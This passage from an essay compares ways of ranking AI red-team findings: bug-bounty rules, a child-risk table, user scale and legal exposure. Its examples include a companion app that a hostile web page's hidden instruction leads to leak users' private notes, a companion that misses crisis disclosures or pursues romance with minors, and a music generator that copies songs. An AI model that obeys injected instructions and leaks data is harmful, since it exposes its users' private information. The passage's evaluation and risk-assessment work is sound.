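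The leak's grade depends on details unrelated to what the attacker steals. Under Microsoft's rules, the leak is Important because the user had to ask the companion to open the page. If the app fetched a preview of every link it received, the same page could steal the same notes with no click, and the leak would be Critical. Under OpenAI's rules, a report of a hidden instruction that worked 20% of the time would be excluded, even though the attacker could steal notes from one user in five. If the attacker rewrote the instruction so that it worked 50% of the time, the report could earn a reward.

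Common Sense Media's table ranks the leak below the romance because few teenagers are likely to come across a hostile page, but that would change if someone spread one. Microsoft grades the leak by what an attacker could do, which makes more sense for a flaw that someone can deliberately exploit.

None of the three schemes accounts for the songwriter's loss from the copied song. Microsoft's rating depends on how secret the training data is, so copying an unreleased demo from a confidential collection could be Important, while copying a worldwide hit is Low at most. The Common Sense Media rating is Minimal because a near-copy of a pop song does a child almost no harm. A music company could use the same table but judge the consequences for songwriters instead of children. If it rated the loss "considerable" and the copying "occasional", the rating would rise from Minimal to Moderate.

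The slur is the only one of the six that clearly fits one of Microsoft's content categories. OpenAI's public programme would probably exclude it because the company gives rude language as an example of what it won't reward. A song that used the same trick to humiliate a named pupil would be more likely to qualify, but OpenAI's exception refers to user harm, and the pupil may never have used the product.

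The song that imitates a singer's voice would fit Microsoft's category for false or misleading content only if someone made it to deceive the public. Testers can't tell the maker's intent from the song, so they can only report how close the voice is to the singer's and how someone could misuse it.

### How many people a failure reaches

Common Sense Media also considers scale, since a failure rate that might be tolerable in a niche product can harm huge numbers of young people in a popular one. For example, if a companion app has 1,000,000 weekly users and 0.1% of them disclose a crisis in a given week, that is 1,000 disclosures.

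| Share of disclosures missed | People missed each week |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50 |
| 25% | 250 |

An app that misses 5% just meets the 95% threshold, but still fails 50 people a week. OpenAI claims over a billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. At the same invented disclosure rate, a chatbot of that size could meet the threshold and miss 50,000 people a week. A large company should therefore keep missed crises on its list of problems to fix even if its product passes.

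The choice of denominator can change a rating. The companion in the first finding misses 25% of disclosures, which sounds at least "occasional", so its rating in the table is Unacceptable. But the 250 people affected are only 0.025% of the app's users, so an assessor who used all users as the denominator might call the failure "unlikely" and lower the rating to High. For a missed crisis, the share of disclosures is the better choice, because the companion can only miss a disclosure when a user makes one.

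False alarms grow with the user base too. If the app wrongly showed a crisis message to 1% of the other 999,000 users, 9,990 people would see one without needing it. That is more than ten times the 950 people an app with 95% detection would correctly refer. This ratio may be acceptable if the message only gives a hotline number, but probably isn't if each alert leads to a call to the user's parents.

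An average week's traffic can understate the risk of leaked memories. If ten of the million users came across the hostile page that week, a 20% success rate would mean two leaks. If the attacker then posted the link in a popular fan forum and 10,000 users asked their companions to open it, there would be about 2,000. A posted link wouldn't normally cause a thousandfold rise in the number of people who disclose a crisis. Estimates based on past traffic are therefore safer for accidental failures than for those an attacker can cause.

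The number of users matters less for a music generator, because one person can make a song that a million others hear. Testers could estimate how many people might hear a song and how many it targets, since a slur in a song that spreads around a school is very different from the same slur in a song that stays on one person's phone.

### Three grounds for ranking

Ranking by security impact has practical advantages. Testers can check whether private notes left the app, so they have little to disagree about. The victims of an injection usually did nothing wrong, and an attacker can reuse a working method on thousands of people. Engineers often know how to reduce the damage, for example by blocking outgoing requests.

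The worst failures of a companion app may involve no attacker and no stolen data. A company that ranked findings only by security impact would fix a data leak before it fixed the app's failure to recognize a user in crisis. Under the same ranking, a music generator without tools would have almost no findings to fix. The rules can also affect what outsiders report. Piao and colleagues found that AI companies' disclosure policies accept technical flaws more often than harmful outputs.

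Ranking first by severity to users puts the missed crisis at the top, where most people would probably expect it. This approach can handle omissions as well as harmful text, and it doesn't require an attacker. But severity is a matter of judgement. Parents and experts disagreed about the same Character.AI chats, and a company under pressure to release a product has an incentive to call a "severe" harm "significant". In Common Sense Media's table, that change would lower an "infrequent" harm from Unacceptable to High. Clinicians could reduce this problem by assigning severity before anyone knows how often the product fails.

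Ranking findings by how severely they harm users also leaves out people who don't use the product, such as the songwriter, the singer and the target of the slur. A music company would therefore have to count harm to everyone affected.

Legal deadlines and potential damages can persuade managers who are unmoved by a severity label. SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation claim $1,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater. The law firm ZwillGen points out that plaintiffs don't need to prove a financial loss and that damages can add up over repeated interactions. If each of the 250 missed disclosures were a violation and everyone affected sued successfully, one week would cost the company at least $250,000, plus legal fees. The real figure would probably be much lower, because few people sue and a court might decide that a company with a working protocol doesn't break the law every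 time the chatbot misses a message.

Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A romance failure that affected 300 children could cost up to $1.5 million if the company was negligent, or $4.5 million if it acted intentionally. A company that read its testers' report and did nothing might find it harder to argue that it was only negligent.

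The main objection to ranking findings by legal exposure is that exposure depends on when and where a failure happens. In California, a companion's non-sexual romance with a 14-year-old falls outside SB 243's specific rules for minors but will come under Adam's Law from July 2027, though the harm to the child is the same before and after that date. Exposure also depends on who can afford to sue. Record companies have sued the makers of music generators, so this ranking could put a copied hit song far above a slur aimed at a schoolchild whose family has no lawyer.

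Legal exposure can give companies a reason not to look for problems. SB 243's duties towards minors apply only when the company knows that the user is a minor, and ZwillGen notes that the law leaves open when a company has that knowledge. A company might therefore prefer not to learn its users' ages, though Adam's Law makes this harder by requiring companies either to determine ages or to apply the main protections for children to everyone. Even with that law, companies may worry more generally that a written test report could become evidence in court. A company that ranked findings only by legal exposure could lower its apparent risk by testing less, without making its users any safer.
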